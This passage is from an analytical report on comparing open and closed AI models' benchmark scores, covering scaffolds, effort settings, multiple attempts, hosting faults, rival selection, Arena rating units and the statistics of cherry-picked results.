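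A claim that open models have caught up depends more on how the models rank than on their absolute scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, where a new scaffold can substantially change which models seem best. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which scores shifted but the ranking remained stable. Whether a new scaffold changes the ranking therefore has to be checked separately for each test.

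Scaffolds also set limits that are easy to overlook, such as how many steps a model can take. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested an open coding model on writing single functions for an existing program. The model scored 39.6 with a limit of 10 steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75. A reader who saw only the lower score would greatly underestimate the model. Some details matter much less. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling coding agents to write tests, or not to, changed the results by at most 2.6 points.

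### Memory and effort on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a scaffold can change a result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

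OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize later found the same effect. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores for both setups at six effort settings:

| Effort setting | Standard | Adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
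| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score varied by 45 points across effort settings in the standard setup and by about 3 in the adapted one. More effort did not always raise the score or the cost. The model scored lower at "low" than with no reasoning, and in the standard setup the run with no reasoning cost almost $50,000, compared with about $26,000 at "max". Readers therefore can't use a rule of thumb to correct for differences in effort, and need scores at comparable settings.

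Effort settings with the same label aren't necessarily comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three levels and Astra has six, so "max" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for both. A difference of one level can also change which model leads. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at its highest setting, but one level lower it tied with its main rivals at 62, as Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

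Headline claims can also easily omit the setup described in the test report. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score of 99.9% in its opening paragraph without naming the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize had published both scores on the day of the launch. A fair comparison between OpenAI's models uses the standard setup, where the score rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

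For the models of late 2026, the setup changes the order as well as the scores. Faisal reports that in the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. With software adapted to each developer's models, Argon scored 97.5%, and Astra's lead over it shrank from 20.5 points to 2.5. All of these models are closed, so mismatched setups also affect comparisons between closed models.

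### A common scaffold or each model's best

Testers disagree about which kind of score is fairer. ARC Prize prefers to use the same minimal scaffold for every model, so that only the model differs. After OpenAI published its higher scores in July, ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from official results to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Epoch AI adds that adjusting the scaffold for each model encourages testers to keep tuning it until the score goes up. A standard scaffold is also easier for others to rerun.

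But using the same scaffold for every model can still favor some of them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and its products keep it too. If a scaffold discards that reasoning, the test partly measures how well the model performs under conditions it wasn't trained for. Another developer's model may be affected less, or not at all.

Running each model in its best scaffold avoids this handicap, but the score then measures the model and scaffold together, and it depends on how much work went into the scaffold. Starace notes that the evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in one study and did less for the others. Developers know their own models and have a strong incentive to do this tuning. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* found that developers' reported scores on software repair were 2 to 4 points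 above the best results in open-source scaffolds, and attributed the difference to the scaffolds.

Each method supports a different claim. Evidence that an open model is as capable as a closed one should come from running both in the same scaffold, and preferably in several, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends. To show that a business can replace a closed product with an open model and lose nothing, a test should run each model in the best scaffold the business could get, at a similar cost.

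Mixing the two methods supports neither claim. Suppose an open model scores 50% on SWE-bench Pro in a scaffold that its developer has tuned. That is 4.1 points above Claude Opus 4.5's score in the common scaffold (45.9%), but 5.4 points below its score in Claude Code (55.4%). The developer could report the 4.1-point lead using only accurate numbers.

The simplest remedy is to report both. ARC Prize now does this on its leaderboard and labels each setup. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors do the same for every benchmark in a release and publish the results at launch.

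### Several attempts at each task

A single-try score is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. Testers often repeat the whole test, typically 8 to 32 times for GPQA Diamond according to Epoch AI, and average the results. The average is still a single-try score, but it is more precise.

A best-of-several score usually counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

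1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in four independent tries about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.76).

Allowing four attempts per task raises a benchmark score of 30% to 76% only if the model has a 30% chance of solving every task on each attempt. If it always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, more attempts don't raise its score. Extra attempts can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose a closed model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while an open model has a 30% chance on each task. The closed model leads 50% to 30% with one attempt, but the open model leads 76% to 50% with four.

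The formula can also bound a single-try score that a release omits. Willison noted that OpenAI reported 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled programs. If the attempts were independent, Astra's single-try score was between 70% and 99.2%, so a rival's single-try score of 85% could be higher or lower than Astra's.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is reasonable when users can easily recognize a success. A hacker who gets into a system on the fourth try knows it, which is one reason to allow several attempts on hacking tasks, as AISI did. Someone with four different answers to a medical question has no similar way to tell which is right. Some scaffolds generate several candidates and pick one without access to the answer key, for example by running tests on each program. The score then fairly describes the scaffold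 and model together, provided that the rival was also allowed to generate several candidates.

Majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and submits its most common answer, doesn't need an answer key. It makes the model more consistent, but not always more accurate. On a question with two possible answers, five votes raise a model's chance of being right from 60% to 68%, but lower it from 30% to 16%. Voting therefore raises the score on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on the others. The cost rises in proportion to the number of votes, and the method works best on questions with short answers that a program can compare.

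A subtler method is to rerun only the tasks that scored badly. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a custom scaffold with Claude Opus 4.8. They then used Claude Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, but it can only raise the total. Suppose any run of a game is equally likely to score 60 or 90, for an average of 75. Rerunning the game whenever it scores 60 and keeping the higher score raises the average to 82.5, even if the second model is no better than the first.

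### Faults in hosting

Many companies host open models for customers, and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else the same. Every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts rejected requests because of traffic limits, and some returned empty answers or cut them off early. Others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In one case an intermediary service failed to pass on the effort setting correctly, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three effort levels.

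Such faults lower the score because a missing answer counts as a wrong one. If a model would have scored 80% but its host loses a tenth of the answers at random, it scores 72%. Epoch AI deliberately counted errors as failures in this experiment, after up to three retries. In its regular evaluations, it usually resolves errors before publishing a score, so those scores should be less affected.

Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, than with the established Qwen3. Scores from outside testers are therefore most likely to be too low in the first days after a launch, when people argue about whether an open model has caught up. The interface a tester uses can also affect scores. MiniMax, which develops open models, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the one most testers use.

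Private benchmarks are especially exposed to hosting faults. *How far behind are open models* explains that testers who want to keep their questions secret may avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use outside hosts that promise not to store the data. Hosting faults could therefore explain part of open models' longer lag on private tests, although the paper does not estimate how much.

A tester can check a host by reproducing one published score:

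1. Choose a public test for which the developer has published a score, and run it through the host with the developer's settings.
2. If the scores agree, within the margin expected from chance, go on to the private test.
3. If the host's score is too low, look for empty and cut-off answers, and run the public test again on the developer's own service. This reveals no private questions.
4. If the developer's service reproduces the published score, the host is at fault. If it also falls short, the settings may be wrong or the published score too high.

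The public test should resemble the private one, because a host that handles short questions well may still cut off an agent after an hour of work. Epoch AI says this kind of checking is laborious and costly, and is one of the main reasons independent evaluations of open models take so long.

### How accurate developers' own scores are

Reproducing published scores is also a check on the developers. Epoch AI compared eight published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results, using the best model it had tested from each developer:

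| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
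| Qwen 3 (open) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (open) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI found no sign that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's result that Mistral had endorsed.

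The check could have missed a published score that was too high by less than about 4 to 6 points, because Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points. Those standard errors mostly reflect chance in which 198 questions were chosen for the test. The developers had used the same questions, so a stricter comparison was possible.

Six of the seven scores reported by developers were slightly higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference was 1.25 points for the four closed models and 1.0 for the three open ones. Using the developers' scores would therefore have changed the average gap between open and closed models by only 0.25 points.

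Readers can usually trust published scores on simple question tests to within a few points, whether the model is open or closed. One exception is Gemini's MMLU score, which outside researchers tried to reproduce and missed by more than six points. A claim that depends on a lead of one or two points needs better evidence than the scores the two developers published.

An accurate score on an agent test can still be the wrong one to compare, because testers may use different scaffolds. This is less of a problem on GPQA Diamond, which needs no tools and hardly any scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 45.9% and 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro could both be correct, and an outsider who reproduced either would still not know how the model compares with a rival in another scaffold. Measures that combine several benchmarks can have the same problem. Ho and colleagues note that the benchmark results Epoch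 AI collects from outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for different models. Pooling many such results averages out accidental differences, but it does not remove an advantage that one group of developers has on most of the tests.

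## Checking which rival models were chosen

Two scores can come from the same test, run in the same way, and still reveal little about the frontier if the closed model was an easy one to beat. Checking the rivals takes four steps:

1. List each rival with its release date, effort setting and price.
2. Name the strongest model that the public could use on the day of the claim. An independent index gives a reasonable first answer, but a claim about one skill needs the leader in that skill.
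3. See whether that model is in the table and has a score in every row.
4. Count how many tests the new model wins against that rival alone.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation page for a model launched on 16 July 2026, passes the third step almost completely. Its table includes Claude Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) called the most advanced widely available model at the time, though a few of Fable 5's cells are empty. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on 9 July, a month after Fable 5's release on 9 June, according to Webteractive's company blog. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol and $3 and $15 for K3. Two more rivals, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, belonged to the previous generation.

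The table has 31 coding and agent tests. The fourth step gives a different picture for each rival:

| Rival | Effort setting | Tests on which K3 leads |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | max, with fallback | 11 of 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | max | 30 of 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | extra high | 30 of 30 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | max | 25 of 25 |

Some of these leads are only a tenth of a point, and the scaffolds often differ. Still, if Moonshot AI had left out Fable 5, K3 would have seemed to lead on most of these tests.

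"With fallback" means that a backup model took over some of Fable 5's tasks, so Fable 5's column partly measures another model. Moonshot AI discloses that this happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a coding test. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, the official leaderboard marks 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded. K3 leads Fable 5 on both tests, and without them the number of tests on which it leads falls to 9 of 27.

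OpenAI treated the same problem differently in November. When it compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, it excluded nine tasks that a backup model had completed from Fable's score, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), think either approach is defensible. Safety filters limit what a customer can get done, but a blocked task is poor evidence of a model's ability.

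### Easier rivals

The easiest rival to beat is often a model that used to lead. In December, EconoTimes gave a gap of 11 to 12 points for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was roughly its distance from Claude Opus 5.5, the leader of the Intelligence Index in October. But Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 65, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), so K3.1 Pro, with 46 or 47, was 18 or 19 points behind the leader.

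A rival model can be new and expensive without being the strongest one available. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) wrote that K3.1 Pro "dethrones" several models on the index, including GPT-6 Astra. 字母榜 (2026) titled its article *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra*, meaning that K3.1 Pro thrashes Astra even with one hand held back. Astra was then OpenAI's flagship, but Opus 5.5 scored higher on the index, and 字母榜's article puts K3.1 Pro behind Opus on GDPval-AA, a rating of practical office work. On a 3D-modeling test with tools, K3.1 Pro scored 92.7%, behind Astra's 95.9% and Opus's 96.2%.

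Most closed developers also sell cheaper models under the same family name. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index on 27 October, K3.1 Pro scored 46, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36. A claim that K3.1 Pro matches "Claude 5.5" could therefore refer to a model that scored 12 points higher or one that scored 10 points lower. A tier's rank can also change between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the leading American models in July, but by November Sol was OpenAI's everyday tier. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and GPT-6.2 Astra 62, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and 极客公园.

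The effort setting can matter as much as the tier. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 at low effort, so K3.1 Pro was either 11 points ahead of it or 12 behind, depending on the setting. Opus cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at max. A lower setting is fair in a comparison at equal cost, provided the headline mentions the cost.

Restricting a comparison to models of similar size or price is reasonable for a buyer with a fixed budget, but it leaves out frontier models, and a strict filter can leave a single rival. Before the weights of Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro were released, Artificial Analysis classed the model as proprietary and compared it with models in the same price range, whose median score was 27. The site compares open models only with other open models of similar size, so publishing the weights would change K3.1 Pro's "comparable" rivals even though the model itself stayed the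 same.

Price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. K3's token prices were far below Fable 5's, but it took more turns to finish its work. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, K3 took 83 turns per task, Fable 5 took 67 and Sol took 50. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) put K3's average cost at $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8's. On another measure, The Decoder reported that K3 cost about $0.94 per task, roughly half as much as Opus 4.8. Whether K3 and Opus 4.8 belong in the same price class therefore depends on the work.

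Some comparisons count a model as open before its weights are released. Andreas Maier wrote in a newsletter about Moonshot AI's launch of K3.1 Pro that "open-weight" described an intention during the model's first twelve days on sale. On 27 October, the best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 on the new index. Artificial Analysis gave both figures, so a reader could report that open models were 12 points behind the leader with K3.1 Pro included, or 26 points behind without it. Moonshot AI kept its promise to release the weights this time, but a claim made before the release date should count only models whose weights people can already download.

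### Which rivals developers named

Four releases from 2026 show how the check works on the rivals that developers put forward:

| Release | Rivals named | Strongest public rival | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (open, April) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Possibly GPT-5.5, released the same month | No |
| Kimi K3 (open, 16 July) | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
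| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, 23 October) | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed, 17 November) | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes |

The K2.6 rivals are those in Developments Today's *Kimi K2.6 enters the frontier race with an open-weight pitch*, and the K3.1 Pro rivals are the two that Moonshot AI names in its opening comparison. The month of release isn't precise enough to show whether Moonshot AI could have compared K2.6 with GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 came out a few days after K2.6, Moonshot AI could not have included it, although anyone repeating the claim in May could have.

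The three open releases show that an open developer can choose strong rivals and disclose awkward details about them. All three come from one company, so they aren't evidence of how open developers behave in general.

The comparisons that 凤凰网 reported for GPT-6.2 Astra include no open model. One release isn't enough to show that closed developers routinely leave open models out. But if they compare their models only with each other, readers have to get direct comparisons with open models from independent testers or from open developers, who have their own reasons for choosing particular tests and rivals.

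### A fixed target and a moving frontier

The choice of rival also shapes estimates of how quickly open models catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research company SemiAnalysis, measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each "era". They found that the time halved with each era:

| Era | Closed target | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
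|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, from 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, alternative target | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, to July 2024. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 gives almost 20 months.

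Cloutier and colleagues changed the tests with each era because they think every benchmark eventually becomes too easy to separate the leading models. School mathematics problems could distinguish models in 2023 but not reasoning models such as o1. For the agentic era, the researchers chose tests of command-line work, web research, software engineering and customer service in banking.

This is a good reason to change tests, but the choice of tests and models still depends heavily on judgment. The researchers say they picked benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity" and models by what they took to be expert consensus. They ran most of the tests themselves, which avoids many of the problems with developers' scores. They scaled the results on each test so that the era's best was 100, then averaged the tests with equal weight.

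The halving of the catch-up time depends partly on which model starts the latest era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. The catch-up time fell from 8.5 months by 44% if Opus 4.5 is the target, but by only 29% if GPT-5.2 is. Three eras provide only two changes to compare, which is too few to support a forecast.

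Comparing an open model with a fixed target also gives a different result from comparing it with the best closed model at the time. Suppose closed developers release models that score 50 in January, 60 in April and 70 in July, and an open model scores 52 in July. The open model has caught up with January's model in six months, but it is 18 points behind July's. Its lag is three months, because April's model was the first closed one to score at least 52. Once an open model passes a fixed target, the gap counts as permanently closed, even if newer closed models are far ahead. When DeepSeek-R1-0528 passed o1-preview in May 2025, Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI had released o3.

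By the study's figures, leading closed developers released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. At those rates, they released about two models during the 8.5 months open models took to catch up in the reasoning era, and about three during the 4.8 months it took in the agentic era. Open models caught up faster in the agentic era, but closed developers had probably released at least as many newer models by the time they did. Those newer models may have been smaller improvements, so this doesn't show that the gap grew.

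K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the study's combined measure about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, but SemiAnalysis' staff preferred Fable for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones.

The scaling may also have helped K3. In Moonshot AI's table, K3 scored 33.4 on the banking test and Fable 5 scored 26.8. If 33.4 is the best result, scaling it to 100 raises Fable's score to 80 and widens K3's lead from 6.6 points to almost 20. On the software-engineering test, where the best score was 73, the same scaling widens Fable's lead only from 2.5 points to 3.4. SemiAnalysis' own scores may differ, but the method always magnifies differences on tests where every model scores low.

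A later SemiAnalysis test fits the staff's preference better. In November, Kan and colleagues reported results on GDPx, which has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best models from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic were Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon, at 10.9%, and another Gemini model, at 10.1%. Every open model on the leaderboard therefore scored 10.1% or less, at most about half of Astra's score. The leading closed models had also changed since August, so the difference between the two studies reflects new rivals as well as new tests.

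### Ratings, percentages and countries

Even when a report compares the right rivals, the unit it uses for the gap can make the gap look smaller than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report describes the 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7% and concludes that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed".

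The 2.7% comes from dividing 39 by 1,464. But Arena's ratings resemble those in chess, where only differences between ratings have a meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged, yet it would shrink the American lead to 1.6%. The usual chess formula converts a difference of *d* points into the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

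A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The lead is modest and may matter little to an ordinary user, but "56 to 44" describes it better than "2.7%".

The 39 points also measure the gap between two countries, not between closed and open models. To compare closed and open models, Stanford HAI uses Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, the best open model, which is rated at 1,454 points. Claude leads by 49 points, so it would be expected to win 57% of the time. The main text gives this lead as 3.4% and the chapter highlights give it as 3.3%, probably because one divides by the open model's rating and the other by the closed model's.

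| Comparison | Difference in points | Stanford HAI's percentage | Expected wins for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and open, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed and open, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Closed and open, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% or 3.3% | 57% |
| US and China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The chapter highlights describe the gap between the US and China as "effectively closed" and the gap between closed and open models as "reopened", but the two gaps differ by 10 points, or about one win in 100. The descriptions differ mostly because of where each comparison starts. The US-China gap was large in 2023, while the gap between closed and open models had almost vanished in August 2024.

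"Chinese" and "open" are easy to confuse because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. But some Chinese models are closed. Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was rated higher than the best open model, so Stanford HAI cannot have counted it as open. American companies also publish weights, as Amazon did with Ergo. News reports often switch between the two categories. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* presented K3 as a sign that China was closing in on an American rival and recalled an earlier consensus that Chinese models were at least six months behind. A reader who repeats such a figure for open models needs to check that the best Chinese model in the comparison was open and that no American open model was better.

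### Models that the public cannot use

Laboratories can hold a finished model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. They argue that longer safety testing by closed developers does not explain why open models now catch up faster, since GPT-4's delay was longer.

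That argument concerns the trend, but a delay of four months still matters to the size of the gap. If both sides' delays were known, the lag between the ends of training would be

lag at release + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay.

K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5. If K3 really was as capable, and Mythos finished training when Cloutier and colleagues assume, K3's lag was 151 days minus the time Moonshot AI took to release it after training. If that took 30 days, the lag was about four months. Outsiders rarely know how long either company waited between training and release, and they know even less about models that a company never releases.

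A comparison of publicly available models still suits a buyer, who can't use anything else. But it may misjudge the gap by months in either direction for a government that wants to know which company or country has the most capable system. Open developers also withhold stronger versions. According to Maier, Moonshot AI deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working software exploits before publishing the weights.

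## Calculating how selection produces apparent parity

A developer who runs 20 tests and publishes the best few can make a weaker model look equal without reporting any wrong numbers. The model may have been lucky on those tests, or it may be better at a few things. A reader can calculate how large each effect is likely to be. The usual statistical corrections deal only with luck, so the second effect needs a different remedy.

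### The error in one score

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar questions that its makers could have written. Another sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of that chance variation. For questions with right and wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

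where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. A model that scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2.8 points. About 95% of the time, a score lies within 1.96 standard errors (here 5.6 points) of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Part of this error comes from the choice of questions and part from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. Running a test many times averages out the variation in the answers but not the error from the choice of questions. Error bars based only on repeated runs are therefore too narrow for a claim about general ability, though they are fine for a claim about those exact questions.

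The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, so it underestimates the standard error when they come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP tripled. Other sources of error, such as the wording of prompts, are easy to leave out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

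The smallest test in a combined score can contribute most of the error. The standard error of a simple average of *G* independent tests is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, divided by *G*. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) averaged two tests for a family of models, one with 1,319 questions and the other with 14,042. The smaller test accounted for about 91% of the variance (the squared standard error) of the average. They also checked 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on a well-known leaderboard for open models. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to rule out chance.

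### The error in a difference

A parity claim depends on the difference between two scores. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²),

or about 1.4 times the error of one score when the two errors are equal. If both models answered the same questions, the formula becomes

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* SE<sub>A</sub> SE<sub>B</sub>),

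where *r* is the correlation between the models' results question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard. An unusually hard set of questions therefore lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them much the same.

Suppose a closed model answers 415 of 500 questions correctly and an open model answers 400, a lead of 3 percentage points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and the lead would be only 1.2 standard errors. If they answered the same questions, and only the closed model got 35 of them right while only the open model got another 20 right, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points. The lead would then be 2.0 standard errors, just enough to pass the usual 5% test.

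This calculation needs results for each question, which release tables don't contain. Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that on many tests the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of one score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, and 8 points if it takes this into account. Also averaging many answers to each question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

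Many of the tests used for parity claims are too small to detect the gaps in dispute. Miller calculates that detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five takes about 969 questions that both models answer, even if there is no randomness in the answers. With 198 questions and typical randomness, the true difference would have to be about 13 points to be detected that often, or 7.5 points with ten answers to each question.

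### How luck produces ties and wins

Suppose that an open model is truly 3 points behind a closed one on each of 20 independent tests, and that each measured difference has a standard error of 3 points. At about 80% accuracy, a test needs 355 questions per model to give that standard error if the models answer separate sets, or 178 if they answer the same questions and their results correlate at 0.5. GPQA Diamond is close to the second size.

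The open model ties or wins whenever luck favors it by at least 3 points, or one standard error. On a bell curve, that happens 16% of the time. The chance that it happens on at least one of the 20 tests is

1 − 0.84<sup>20</sup> ≈ 97%.

The chances of exactly zero, one and two ties or wins are about 3%, 12% and 21%. That leaves a 64% chance of at least three, enough for a short results table in which the open model never trails. What the table shows depends on which tests the developer publishes:

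| Tests published | Average measured difference (open minus closed) |
|---|---|
| All 20 | −3.0 |
| The five best for the open model | +0.6 |
| Only those it ties or wins | +1.6 |
| The five worst for the open model | −6.6 |

A closed developer could make the gap look more than twice as large by selecting from the same results. Rerunning the chosen tests with new questions would bring the average difference back to about −3 in every row, because the luck would not repeat.

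The gap is clear from the full set of results. The average of all 20 differences has a standard error of 0.67 points (3/√20), so a 3-point deficit is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, although few of the individual tests would show a significant difference.

### How choice produces real leads

Luck plays no part if each of the 20 tests has enough questions to make its result exact, but the gap can still vary from one test to another. If the open model is 5 points behind on average and the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, about two thirds of them lie between 11 points behind and 1 point ahead. The open model then truly leads on 20% of the tests, or about four, by an average of 3.4 points.

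A table of those four tests would show only wins, and anyone who reran them would get the same scores, but the table would not be representative of all 20 tests. A buyer whose work resembles the four tests would be right to choose the open model. The four wins don't show that the model has caught up in general.

Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, built such a table from real results to show how misleading it could be. Their archive holds data sets for programs that classify measurements taken over time, such as heartbeats. The method they presented, "First Quarter Truncation" (FQT), discards the first quarter of every recording. It beat a standard method on all 20 of the data sets they listed, cutting the error rate by an average of 2.7 points. On the full archive of 85 data sets, counting only improvements of at least one point as wins, it won on 19 and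 lost or drew on 66. On one data set it raised the error rate by 23 points. The published scores were exactly reproducible, though some of the wins on small data sets may have been due to chance in which recordings were in the test set.

Selection can do as much for respectable methods. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 data sets, then looked for the subsets that most favored each method:

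| Number of data sets chosen | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

Papers in the field typically use three to six data sets. Even with six, 77% of the methods could reach the top three. The methods with the most uneven results benefited most, and two that ranked anywhere from first to last could appear to be the best on as many as five data sets. An open model with uneven results would benefit in the same way from a short list of tests.

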